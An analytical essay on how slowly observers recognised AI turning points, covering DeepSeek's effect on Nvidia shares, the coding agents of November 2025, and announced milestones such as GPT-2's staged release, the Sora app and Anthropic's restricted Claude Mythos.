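By early January, Lambert was describing a near "freakout" in online AI circles, and his article tried to correct people who took the $5.6 million figure too literally. But few specialists treated V3 as a turning point. Timothy Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, recalled that the model got its share of attention but did not seem like a bombshell, because several companies had released free models that were good but slightly behind the best. Lambert found V3 very capable but did not expect to keep using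 it.

Thompson understood the facts early but did not foresee their effect. He wrote about R1 on Tuesday 21 January, the day after its release, and mentioned its low cost. Six days later he admitted that he had "totally failed to anticipate" what the news would mean to people outside the field. He compared this with his earlier miss in September 2023, when a Huawei phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip stunned officials in Washington. The chip's manufacturer had been making chips of that kind for a year, and Thompson had written about them.

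News of DeepSeek spread further during the week after R1's release. The Financial Times published an opinion article on DeepSeek's efficiency, and Wang discussed the company on CNBC. By Friday 24 January, R1 was tied for first in the style-adjusted ranking of Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two unnamed models. On Saturday, members of a general-interest web forum were discussing *How small Chinese AI start-up DeepSeek shocked Silicon Valley* (2025). On Sunday, dozens of researchers and investors in China met privately to talk about DeepSeek. The blogger Gruber (2025) wrote on Monday that the "full repercussions" had begun to sink in over the weekend.

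Data from the social network Bluesky show the same order. Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026), in *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, collected posts mentioning DeepSeek from 17 groups of users, including AI researchers, economists and marine biologists. The number of posts rose slightly soon after 20 January in the four groups closest to AI practice, but stayed nearly flat until 27 January in most of the others.

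They also measured the rate at which people began posting about DeepSeek when nobody they followed was doing so. On 27 January, this rate was about 340 times its normal level among economists and 19 times among AI researchers. The researchers' normal level was presumably higher because they were already discussing the company. The data begin on 1 January, too late to capture the first reaction to V3, and Bluesky's users are not typical of the public or of investors.

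### Why investors took so long

Lambert pointed out that V3 came out while most of the Western AI world was on holiday. That may explain the quiet first week, but not why the quiet continued for 13 trading days from 6 January. Willison and Karpathy read the report on the day it appeared, despite the holiday. R1 came out well after the holidays and still took a week to affect share prices.

The free app fits the dates much better. Over the weekend of 25 and 26 January, more than a million people downloaded it, and it overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded iPhone app in the United States. Investors who couldn't judge a technical report could understand that ranking. But V3 had been available on DeepSeek's website since December and the public had taken little notice, so free access alone was not enough. By late January, DeepSeek was offering a reasoning model, a kind many people had never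 used because OpenAI reserved o1 for paying customers.

R1 also let users watch its reasoning appear, whereas OpenAI hid o1's intermediate steps. This probably made the app more interesting to try and to show to others, much as screenshots had helped ChatGPT. The effect is hard to separate from that of the price, since both arrived in the same product. Users also could not learn from the app or the visible reasoning what the model had cost to train, which was the news that supposedly threatened Nvidia.

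R1's results may still have made the cost figure more alarming. In December, $5.6 million was the cost of training one of several good models. R1 then matched o1, which had been the only reasoning model of its kind on the market and, in Thompson's view, the clearest sign of OpenAI's lead. A low training cost is much more worrying for a chip maker if it applies to the best models as well as to the second tier. The evidence for the alarming interpretation was therefore incomplete until 20 January, so part of the 32 days was not really delay.

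The most likely explanation for the last week is that investors were watching one another, since a share is worth what other people will pay for it. A fund manager who read the V3 report in December and worried about Nvidia could have sold, but would have lost money relative to competitors if nobody else came to share the worry. By Sunday evening, investors had seen the same headlines and app ranking, and each could assume that the others had too, so many had reason to sell first thing on Monday.

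This would explain why the price dropped in one day instead of falling gradually over a month. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, also notes that prices moved after outside analyses and figures on the app's popularity had circulated. But no source records what the sellers were thinking, so the timing is the only evidence for this explanation.

In July 2026 another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, a model close to the best available. Taboga found that markets reacted almost immediately and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by 1.5%, the same as in January 2025. Investors had apparently learned to watch Chinese releases. The comparison is rough because K3 was expensive, the war between the United States and Iran re-escalated in the same days, and chip shares were falling more widely.

 

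Taboga does not try to separate K3's effects from those of the war and the wider fall. Many companies were reporting their earnings in January 2025, and he likewise makes no claim about how much of that month's fall DeepSeek caused.

### Whether DeepSeek caused the fall

Lee doubted that DeepSeek caused the fall in Nvidia's stock. In Understanding AI's *I don’t believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia’s stock*, he objected that DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia's chips, so its success was not obviously bad for Nvidia. He found the week's delay between R1's release and the fall even harder to explain. He suggested that somebody had warned traders about Donald Trump's plan for tariffs on chips made in Taiwan, where TSMC makes Nvidia's chips. Trump announced the plan later on 27 January. Chip shares did not fall again after the announcement, which is what Lee would expect if traders already knew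 about the plan. He acknowledged that he couldn't prove any of this.

Lee's first objection is about whether investors were right to sell, but they may have sold for a bad reason. A reader replied under the article that DeepSeek had used a limited number of older chips, which made Nvidia's newest ones look overpriced. The app's rise over the weekend makes the week's delay less puzzling. Lee's best evidence is that there was no second fall, but that could have other explanations, such as investors doubting that Trump would carry out the plan.

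DeepSeek also explains the pattern of losses better than tariffs do. AMD, a rival chip designer that also relies on TSMC, fell by 6%, about a third as much as Nvidia. Tariffs on Taiwanese chips should have hurt both, whereas a fall in demand for AI training would mainly hurt Nvidia. Tariffs should also have hurt companies that buy huge numbers of chips, yet Taboga's figures show Meta up 1.9% and Amazon up 0.2%. Thompson had argued that day that cheap AI would help those two companies and might harm Google, whose parent, Alphabet, fell by 4.2%. He thought at the time that all the big technology shares were down, so he was not fitting his argument to the prices. But Microsoft, which he also expected to benefit, fell by 2.1%.

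People also seem to have been worried about DeepSeek before trading began. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, posted late on Sunday night that cheaper AI would increase its use, and Thompson thought the post was almost certainly aimed at the market. DeepSeek was probably the main cause of the fall. A leak about tariffs could have added to it, but nobody has produced evidence of one.

### Late recognition and overreaction

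Nadella was referring to the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who noticed that people often use more of a resource when technology lets them use it more efficiently. If running a model becomes ten times cheaper and people use it twenty times as much, demand for chips doubles. Kahn made the same argument on the day of the fall, adding that reasoning models need more computing power for each answer. Pat Gelsinger, a former Intel chief executive, wrote that the markets were "getting it wrong".

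Demand for chips kept rising. According to Taboga, Nvidia took in $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 and $82 billion in the same months a year later. On OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach models from many companies, weekly use rose from about 0.5 trillion tokens in the week of R1's release to 58 trillion in July 2026. The collapse that investors feared in January 2025 did not happen, but these figures do not prove that DeepSeek increased demand, which might have grown as fast or faster without it.

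Investors were late to recognize that competition had changed, but they were right. Chinese developers could build models close to the best and give them away, and several more did so over the following months. OpenAI responded by releasing free models of its own. On OpenRouter, the proprietary models of the four leading American developers fell from 64% of traffic in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026, although their total use grew almost fortyfold. OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, so the shift was probably smaller elsewhere.

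Investors therefore recognized DeepSeek's importance late and then overreacted. In the terms used for ChatGPT, they had a misplaced expectation, because they saw that DeepSeek mattered but expected it to hurt the wrong company. Some selling was still reasonable given what they knew. Thompson expected Nvidia to survive comfortably but thought its shares faced much more uncertainty than their price had reflected. That uncertainty might have justified a 17% fall even though the feared outcome never came, but one company's later revenue is not enough evidence to judge this.

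## Coding agents that became reliable in November 2025

Programmers can judge a new coding model within hours by giving it their own work, while few investors could have judged DeepSeek's technical report for themselves. Programmers still took about six weeks to start treating the models of November 2025 as a turning point. Simon Willison, whose phrase "inflection point" others later quoted, had used one of those models before its release and hardly noticed a difference.

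### Claims on release day

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November. According to *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, testers found that tasks nearly impossible for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released eight weeks earlier, were now within reach. Opus 4.5 also outscored every human candidate on Anthropic's two-hour hiring exam for performance engineers, although the company let the model make several attempts and choose among them. The gain over Sonnet 4.5 looked much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, where it was 4.3 percentage points.

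OpenAI announced GPT-5.1 on 12 November and, a week later, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for its coding agent, Codex. In *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025), OpenAI called the new model a step towards "a reliable coding partner" and reported that it had worked on single tasks for more than 24 hours in internal tests. The model scored 77.9% on SWE-bench Verified, up from its predecessor's 73.7%, partly because OpenAI let it think for longer. At the predecessor's setting it scored 76.5%, as Willison noted that day. OpenAI also advised developers to keep human reviewers.

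A year later, Willison quoted Anthropic's line about nearly impossible tasks and judged that it had held up. But programmers had read similar claims all month. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, and the state of the art changed three times in seven days, according to TechTalks' *What to know about Claude Opus 4.5* (2025). Because every developer claimed to have the best model in the world, the announcements did little to help programmers identify the one that mattered.

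Opus 4.5 didn't stand out in independent measurements either. It scored 152 on an index that combines many benchmarks, against 148 for Anthropic's September model, Sonnet 4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*. That placed it second among the models tracked at the time. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports a seven-point lead over Sonnet 4.5 on another index, but concludes that the leading models were drawing closer together. Trilogy AI's *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.5* criticised Anthropic for a chart whose shortened axis made modest differences look large.

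Some early reviewers were more impressed. *Claude Opus 4.5 is the best model available*, a review posted on the forum LessWrong, said there were few tasks for which anyone would still choose another model, partly because of a two-thirds price cut. This was a good judgement of which model to use, but the best model on the market can still be too unreliable to trust with a day's work.

### Willison's weekend with the model

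Willison had a preview of Opus 4.5 over the weekend before its release. He used it in Claude Code to prepare a new version of sqlite-utils, one of his software libraries. In two days they changed 39 files, with the model doing most of the work. The preview expired on Sunday evening before he had finished, so he went back to Sonnet 4.5 and kept working at the same pace.

The next day, in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, Willison (2025) called the model excellent but could not say with confidence that he had found a meaningful difference in his work. He blamed himself, because he used to keep a collection of tasks slightly too hard for the best models but hadn't found replacements as models solved them. He asked developers to publish prompts that an old model failed and its successor handled, since he would learn more from these than from another few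 points on a benchmark.

In his anniversary account from November 2026, he instead describes Opus 4.5 as the first model he had used with Claude Code that generally got things right without correction, and did so clearly faster than he could do the work himself. Both accounts can be true if the difference emerged over many jobs. His post from release day shows that he didn't feel the change as soon as he tried the model, but someone who had only the later account would assume that he did.

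### How steady improvement can feel like a jump

*The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (Willison, 2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic had spent most of 2025 training their models to write better code through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a model attempts a task, an automatic check such as a set of software tests determines whether the attempt worked, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The improvement is mostly gradual, but a simple calculation shows how users might experience a sudden change.

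A job of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ if each step, such as editing a file or running a test, succeeds independently with probability *p* and one uncorrected error ruins the job. The table compares two agents.

| Steps in the job | Success at 98% per step | Success at 99.5% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 82% | 95% |
| 50 | 36% | 78% |
| 200 | 2% | 37% |

The agents perform almost equally well on a single step, but the better one succeeds more than twice as often on a job of 50 steps. Jobs of this length are realistic, since Willison wrote in December 2025 that a coding agent must use its tools reliably dozens if not hundreds of times.

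Going from 98% to 99.5% reliability per step cuts errors by 75%. One early customer told Anthropic that errors in using tools and building software had fallen by 50% to 75%, so this is the optimistic end of that range. A 50% cut would give 99% reliability per step and a 61% chance of finishing 50 steps. Developers choose which testimonials to print, so this one is weak evidence of a typical gain, but it shows that gains of this size were plausible.

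The calculation still gives a smooth curve. As reliability per step rises from 98% to 98.5%, 99% and 99.5%, success on the 50-step job rises from 36% to 47%, 61% and 78%. The jump comes from the user's decision about whether to delegate the job. A job might take an hour by hand, or half an hour to explain to an agent and check afterwards, with the whole hour still to do if the agent fails. With an agent that succeeds 36% of the time, the job takes 68 minutes on average, which is longer than doing it by hand. At 78% the average is 43 minutes, and a sensible programmer delegates every such job. The break-even success rate is 50%, but the model's reliability doesn't jump at that point.

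Real errors are less independent than this, but the threshold still describes Willison's experience well. He says that before Opus 4.5 he had to correct Claude Code so often that it did not clearly speed him up.

### Why it took weeks to notice

The same arithmetic explains why a weekend was too short to tell the agents apart. Someone who gave each of them five jobs of ten steps would most likely see four successes from one and five from the other, and could easily attribute the difference to luck. The difference is obvious only on long jobs, which experienced users had learned not to delegate. Checking the work every few steps also turns a long job into a series of short ones. Willison probably did something like this with sqlite-utils, software that other people depend on, and if so he was fixing the weaker model's errors before they could affect later steps.

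Fowler points out that trying longer jobs takes free time, which many programmers did not have until the Christmas break. In December, Willison used Codex with GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model, to translate an HTML parser, a program that interprets web pages, from one programming language to another. The translation took four and a half hours and worked better than he had expected. He then directed a similar translation of a JavaScript interpreter entirely from his phone. Both projects had large sets of existing tests, so the agent could check its own work.

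Willison (2026) called the newer models an inflection point on 4 January 2026, but he had still not reached that view in his review of the year on 31 December. He wrote in the review that he had grown confident in Opus 4.5 over the past month, and that the November models were remarkably effective when they had tests to work against. However, he named the release of Claude Code in February as the most impactful event of 2025. Anthropic had given that release little attention, making it the second item in an announcement about a model. Willison had started the year by predicting that agents were not going to happen.

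The holiday trials also produced some misplaced enthusiasm. Willison later described a brief "form of LLM psychosis", when he started wildly ambitious projects to see how far he could push the agents. He concluded that nobody had needed his slow, insecure, half-finished version of JavaScript, and he quietly abandoned quite a few other projects from the same weeks. He kept his judgement of the models, but in early January it would have been hard to tell that judgement from the excitement.

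Willison recognised the turning point but underestimated how large it was. Within days of his January note, he predicted on a podcast that during 2026 it would become undeniable that language models write good code. By September he thought this had already happened, and in *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (Willison, 2026) he called his predictions for the year pretty unambitious.

Also on 24 November, a programmer made the first commit, or saved change, to a project called Warelay. The commit contained only a standard software licence, so nobody could have recognised its importance at the time. The project was later renamed OpenClaw, and by February it had become a very popular personal AI assistant.

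### Disagreement over the date

By February, prominent programmers were describing the change as sudden. Paul Ford, a writer and former head of a software services firm, wrote in the New York Times that Claude Code "suddenly got much better" in November. He had since revived side projects he had not touched for a decade or more. Andrej Karpathy, who had reacted to DeepSeek's V3 as promptly as Willison, dated the change to December. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on 26 February, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

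Karpathy was exaggerating, as his mention of "a number of asterisks" suggests. People had been getting useful work from these tools for months. Anthropic put Claude Code's annualised revenue at $1 billion by 2 December, and OpenAI said in November that 95% of its engineers used Codex every week. In February 2025, Karpathy had coined the term "vibe coding" for letting a model write software without reading the code, and had found it not too bad for throwaway weekend projects. Willison more carefully described the agents as going from often working to mostly working.

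December makes more sense as the date of a change in how programmers used the models. The models became available in November, programmers tried them seriously in December, and many, including Willison, began using them in their regular work in January. In *So I Will Never Write Code Again*, Danjou dates his own change to January, when he stopped writing code by hand after 25 years. An assistant had already done about 80% of the work on one feature the previous August.

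Witnesses also disagree about which models to credit. In his January note, Willison credited "GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 in November". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) gives the release date as 11 December. Willison's "in November" could refer to Opus 4.5 alone, but Fowler wrote on 1 May that OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in November. Fowler also quotes Willison's sentence and may have taken the date from it, so the two mistakes should not count as independent. By late May, Willison was naming GPT-5.1 instead.

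Willison thus misdated a major product by a couple of weeks, less than two months after its release. This was probably because he did his most surprising December project with GPT-5.2. He may have combined the model that convinced him with the month when he thought the change began. The error also affects the recognition lag, since his note came 53 days after OpenAI announced GPT-5.1, 41 days after Opus 4.5 and 24 days after GPT-5.2.

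Fowler's post also quotes another programmer, Adam Tornhill, as saying that he wrote his last lines of code by hand without realizing they were his last. Tornhill could date them only to "sometime in late 2025".

The turning point was more likely the arrival of reliable coding agents from both Anthropic and OpenAI around November 2025 than the release of Opus 4.5 alone. Both companies had spent a year on similar training, and OpenAI's models became about as reliable as Opus 4.5 within weeks. Programmers would therefore probably have changed their habits that winter even if Anthropic had released nothing.

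### Programmers who saw it differently

Some programmers agreed that the tools worked but wished they didn't. In *We mourn our craft*, Lawson (2026) wrote in February that "the worst fact" about the tools was that they worked, and told doubters to wait six months. He objected to training them on programmers' writing and to having his job reduced to inspecting a machine's output. His testimony about their ability is especially valuable because he had no wish to advertise them.

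Others experienced no sudden change. In *Joy and Curiosity 68*, Ball describes reconsidering his relationship to programming over the whole of 2025, until typing code by hand frustrated him as much as filling in a paper form. In *2026 has been the most pivotal year in my career* (March 2026), a programmer who had recently joined a large C++ project wrote that he was making substantial contributions by his second week, which he thought impossible without AI. He declined to put a number on how much faster he had become, but said that his opinions about AI from late 2024 were obsolete, as he had predicted they would be. People like him, who expected rapid progress and adjusted along the way, may not have had a moment of surprise that could be dated.

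Charity Majors, an engineer quoted by Willison (2026), describes a sudden change in the economics of code, which went from expensive and carefully kept to disposable "practically overnight" in 2025. One of the few numerical records available comes from Willison, who looked for the effect of coding agents on Datasette, his main open-source project. He found that its busiest week since 2018 came in 2026, with 37,022 lines added. If code is now disposable, that figure is a better measure of how much he produced than of how much it was worth.

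Max Woolf, who had been sceptical of coding agents, described a social reason for slow recognition. He spent weeks trying to make the new models fail by giving them projects that would have taken him months, and they kept succeeding. Yet he found it impossible to say in public that Opus 4.5 was an order of magnitude better than models a few months older "without sounding like an AI hype booster". After years of exaggerated announcements, accurate reports sounded exaggerated too. Programmers who had not tried the agents had little reason to believe those who had, so each had to spend weeks testing them.

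This testimony is biased towards agreement. Willison collected much of it under a tag named after the November inflection, and people who tried an agent over Christmas and found it disappointing had little reason to write about it. He also receives early access from developers, and in December he was using a free allowance from Anthropic for previewing one of its models. His release-day post shows that this access did not make him uncritical. Agreement from reluctant witnesses such as Lawson and Woolf is better evidence than the number of enthusiasts.

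### Judgements made in 2026

Willison has continued to publish his judgements as he makes them, and one was already out of date when he gave it. In August 2026 he asked Claude Fable 5, a much stronger Anthropic model, to build a game about a raccoon heist. The result looked like a game but played very poorly. An OpenAI model made a better one, but it was dull after 90 seconds. On 25 September he told a conference in San Jose that making a game fun was still a job for people. The organiser's summary of the talk also distinguishes working game code from engaging play.

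Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 three days before Willison's talk. In October, he told the model to make his strategy game "a LOT more fun". It spent 12 hours testing and rebalancing the game, and he found the result deeply entertaining. On 28 October, in *The October inflection point for vibe game development*, Willison (2026) announced a new turning point and admitted that he had not thought the models could do it. What he told the audience was true of the models he had tried, but one that could do better was already on sale. His correction came 36 days after its release.

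He named this turning point after the month he noticed it, although Opus 5.5 came out in September. By late November his heading for the same change was "September/October".

The claim about games is also harder to confirm than the one about coding. Software tests can show whether a program works, but people have to play a game to tell whether it is fun, and they may judge their own games more generously. Willison had enjoyed four games he made himself, and he says he is not well versed in game design. Several people he met at a conference had similar experiences. In November it was still uncertain whether many players would want such games.

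On the anniversary of Opus 4.5 that month, he wrote that he could not decide whether Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest model, was another inflection point or only an incremental improvement. One sign of an inflection point was that in three weeks he had released three versions of Datasette and five of another program, clearing problems he had put off for years. If he could imagine a piece of software and describe it clearly, Fable seemed able to build it. He had been almost as excited the previous Christmas, and although he was right about the models then, he misjudged many of the projects he started with them.

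## Turning points announced at the time: GPT-2, Sora 2 and Claude Mythos

Willison decides whether a model matters after using it, but developers sometimes announce that their own model matters on the day they reveal it, before most people can check. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, and in 2025 with its video app, Sora. Anthropic did it in April 2026 with Claude Mythos.

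### GPT-2 and the fear of fake text

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. Given an opening sentence, GPT-2 could continue it coherently for a page or more. About half its attempts on familiar subjects were reasonable, although it sometimes described fires burning under water.

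On 14 February 2019, OpenAI warned in *Better language models and their implications* that people could use models like GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It released a technical paper and a version of GPT-2 about a twelfth of the full size, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It called this an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". OpenAI knew that other researchers could build the same thing, and hoped to give the field more time to discuss what to publish.

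The decision was very unpopular. OpenAI had shown the full model to a few journalists before any academics could study it, and one outlet ran a headline telling readers to brace for the robot apocalypse. The digital rights group EFF complained that OpenAI had published only a list of general risks, not a rigorous assessment. It also objected to the phrase "responsible disclosure". In computer security, the phrase means keeping a flaw secret until the software's maker has fixed it, but nobody could fix the public's readiness to believe fake text, and OpenAI had set no date for releasing the model. VentureBeat pointed out that outsiders also could not fully verify OpenAI's results.

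Hugh Zhang, a language researcher at Stanford, argued in *OpenAI*, an article in The Gradient, that secrecy was the wrong defence against this type of technology. Knowing about Photoshop protects people from doctored photographs, and he expected the public to become sceptical of machine-written text in the same way. He contrasted this with nuclear weapons, where governments have to restrict uranium because public awareness protects nobody. He also thought that none of OpenAI's samples were good enough to misuse. He later corrected part of the article because he had looked at the wrong set of raw samples. The right ones were much closer to OpenAI's hand-picked stories.

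OpenAI released GPT-2 in four stages over nine months. OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps between releases allowed time to study the risks and benefits of each model size. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible they found text from the three larger versions.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
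|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The last step added only 0.19 points, which made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Withholding it was also becoming less effective. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters. In November OpenAI reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although a partner institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

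### Whether the GPT-2 warning was wrong or early

If people act on a warning and nothing bad happens, it is hard to tell whether the warning was mistaken or the precautions worked. This problem mostly doesn't arise with GPT-2, because the precautions ended in November 2019. After that, anyone could download the full model, and fairly little harm followed.

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, was one of seven people named on the GPT-2 announcement. Clark (2024) reviewed its predictions five years later in *Import AI 375*. He wrote that everything it predicted, good and bad, had happened, but mostly with much better systems released far later. He also thought that the malicious uses had so far been less significant than OpenAI expected, and that the most disruptive use was probably low-grade writing published to make money, which OpenAI had not listed.

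OpenAI thus predicted roughly the misuses that later models made possible, but its warning about GPT-2 itself was a false alarm. It also correctly believed that language models would become important, and it had evidence for this. Clark says the researchers had compared versions of different sizes, seen abilities grow with size, and concluded that they could build much stronger successors just by scaling up.

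Clark says OpenAI misjudged the timing because it had imagined what an evil version of itself might do with GPT-2. Few groups had OpenAI's skill and money, and misuse became common only once products such as ChatGPT made the technology very easy to use. He also suspects that withholding the model encouraged others to copy it, partly to prove OpenAI wrong. Training GPT-2 cost perhaps $50,000 in 2019 and, by Clark's rough estimate, $250 five years later, so no developer could have controlled access for long.

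Clark told MIT Technology Review in 2019 that the field would need historical examples of how to handle risky research, and that OpenAI was creating one with GPT-2. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had adopted a staged release for its own language model, approved of the gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". OpenAI's example influenced at least a few people. Clark, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, all named on the announcement, later helped found Anthropic, which withheld Mythos seven years after GPT-2.

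### Sora and the "ChatGPT for creativity"

OpenAI launched the Sora app on 30 September 2025, along with its underlying video model, Sora 2. Users could create short videos from typed descriptions, put themselves and their friends in them, and share them in a feed. Altman (2025) wrote on his blog that day that the launch felt to many at OpenAI like "the 'ChatGPT for creativity' moment", and that creativity might be about to go through a Cambrian explosion. He also worried that the app could become addictive or be used for bullying. He wrote that OpenAI would change the app if most users did not feel after six months that it had improved their lives, and would close it if the changes did not work.

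Early demand seemed to support the comparison with ChatGPT. Bill Peebles, who led the Sora team, said the app reached a million downloads in less than five days. ChatGPT had taken about as long to reach a million users, but Sora was open only to people in the United States and Canada with an invitation. On 3 October Altman wrote that OpenAI's rapid changes to the app reminded him of ChatGPT's early days.

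In March 2026, just under six months after the launch, OpenAI announced that it was shutting the app down. Altman had only said that the launch felt like the "ChatGPT for creativity" moment to people at OpenAI, and there is no reason to doubt him. But comparing a product to ChatGPT implies that huge numbers of people will keep using it, so the comparison was also a claim about the app, and that claim was wrong.

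Observers could not have distinguished the two products by their first five days. A download can reflect mere curiosity, and people had many reasons to be curious about an app that put their friends in films. Altman gave a better clue on 3 October, when he wrote that people were making far more videos than OpenAI had expected, many of them for very small audiences, and that the company would "have to somehow make money for video generation". Each video used expensive computing power whether or not anybody watched it, so heavy use could make the app's finances worse. This may have contributed to the closure, although OpenAI had plenty of other uses for its chips.

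Altman's larger prediction about creativity could still come true through coding agents, which also let Willison and others go quickly from an idea to a game in the autumn of 2026. If many more people start making games this way, the prediction will have come true through a different tool from the one Altman expected.

### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks of testing, Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in an operating system with a reputation for security. Another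 was in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times.

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Mythos scored 83.1% on CyberGym, a benchmark built from real software flaws, compared with 66.6% for Anthropic's next-best model. Mythos therefore failed about half as many tasks. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, explain that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into working attacks and combine them into a complete attack. They call this ability a "step-change" and one of the primary reasons for the restricted release.

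The British government's AI Security Institute also found a large improvement, but described it more calmly. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the institute calls Mythos "a step up" at a time when AI was already improving rapidly at cyber tasks. The improvement was largest on simulated attacks with many steps. A month later the institute tested a newer version, which completed one simulated network in six of ten attempts and another in three of ten, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. No model had completed the second network before. Given the arithmetic of coding agents, we would expect gains to be concentrated in long tasks.

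Anthropic gave Mythos to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers found them. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also received access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It hoped to eventually release models as capable as Mythos to everyone, but first wanted safeguards that would block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to test those safeguards on a less risky model.

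Willison (2026) gave his opinion the same day in a post titled *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. He had taken weeks to call the November coding models an inflection point, even though, unlike Mythos, they were available to him.

### Doubts about the danger

The Decoder asked whether Mythos was too dangerous to release, and the British testers had given some grounds for doubt. They stressed ordinary precautions such as regular updates and strong access controls, which suggests that well-run organisations could do something to protect themselves. They also thought that other models with similar abilities would probably follow soon, in which case withholding one model would delay the risk only briefly. A simulated network may also be an easier target than a company whose staff are watching for intruders.

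Anthropic agreed, correctly, that similar models would soon appear, and gave this as its reason for hurrying. On 1 September, less than five months after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that it would at first limit the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

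Others repeated the warning. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, issued a joint statement urging leaders to prepare for AI-enabled attacks within months rather than years, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Anthropic may have persuaded the Five Eyes and the other signatories, or they may have reached the same view independently, but their warnings are not evidence that the feared attacks happened.

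Anthropic's claim about what Mythos could do has therefore held up well, but its claim about the danger is much harder to judge. Little happened after the precautions around GPT-2 ended, whereas partners given Mythos spent months repairing software that an attacker with a similar model might have exploited. If no catastrophe comes, sceptics will say that Anthropic exaggerated, and Anthropic can reply that the repairs worked. Programmers have argued since January 2000 about whether the "millennium bug" was similarly exaggerated or was fixed in time.

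### Fable 5 and the export controls

In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which Willison describes as "a defanged Mythos". It would solve most problems but blocked security work. Three days later the US government placed it under export controls that effectively banned it, and users regained access on 1 July.

The government's three-day recognition lag leaves out about two months in which American officials had warning that a model of this kind existed. Anthropic had been discussing the abilities of Mythos with them since at least April, and in June the public became able to use such a model. Willison does not explain why the government imposed the controls or lifted them. The ban would count as a false alarm only if officials overreacted to a model whose safeguards were adequate all along. They may instead have obtained changes or assurances that made them comfortable with lifting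 it.

Willison considers Fable an inflection point because, he says, a model of this class can solve a problem "with brute force" if it has a clear goal and the right tools. This has little to do with security. In November he connected two such models to five microphones in a room full of boxes, and they located a mysterious beep to within about 40 centimetres. Anthropic had noticed these broader abilities. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos reported a striking leap on many benchmarks, and the company attributed the model's security skills to its general strength in coding and reasoning. But the announcement was about security, and most people could discover the broader abilities only by using Fable.

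### Why Mythos was easier to judge than ChatGPT

Anthropic was worried about Mythos's ability to find flaws in software, and it could measure that ability before anyone outside the company had used the model. The people who maintain a program can confirm a reported flaw by reproducing it, and they had already fixed the flaws Anthropic published as examples. In November 2022, OpenAI had no comparable test for ChatGPT, because the important fact about ChatGPT was how many people would want it.

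Some of Mythos' later results were harder to check. In July researchers at Anthropic used the model to find improved attacks on two cryptographic methods. One attack seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. The other was a faster attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says that neither attack affected any system in use. *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026), on a cryptography blog, explains that anyone can verify the HAWK attack by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme for a few hours. Checking a subtle speed-up like the AES result is much harder. A computer can check a formal proof, but experts still have to make sure that it proves the statement that matters.

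The case of GPT-2 had also shown that measuring a model's ability doesn't measure its danger. In one group of readers, 72% found articles written with GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked out some of the better GPT-2 articles, but a propagandist could do that too. Even so, few people seem to have used GPT-2 for harm. Misuse depends on how many people want to do something harmful and whether a new tool is easier than what they already have, and a laboratory test of the model can't measure either.

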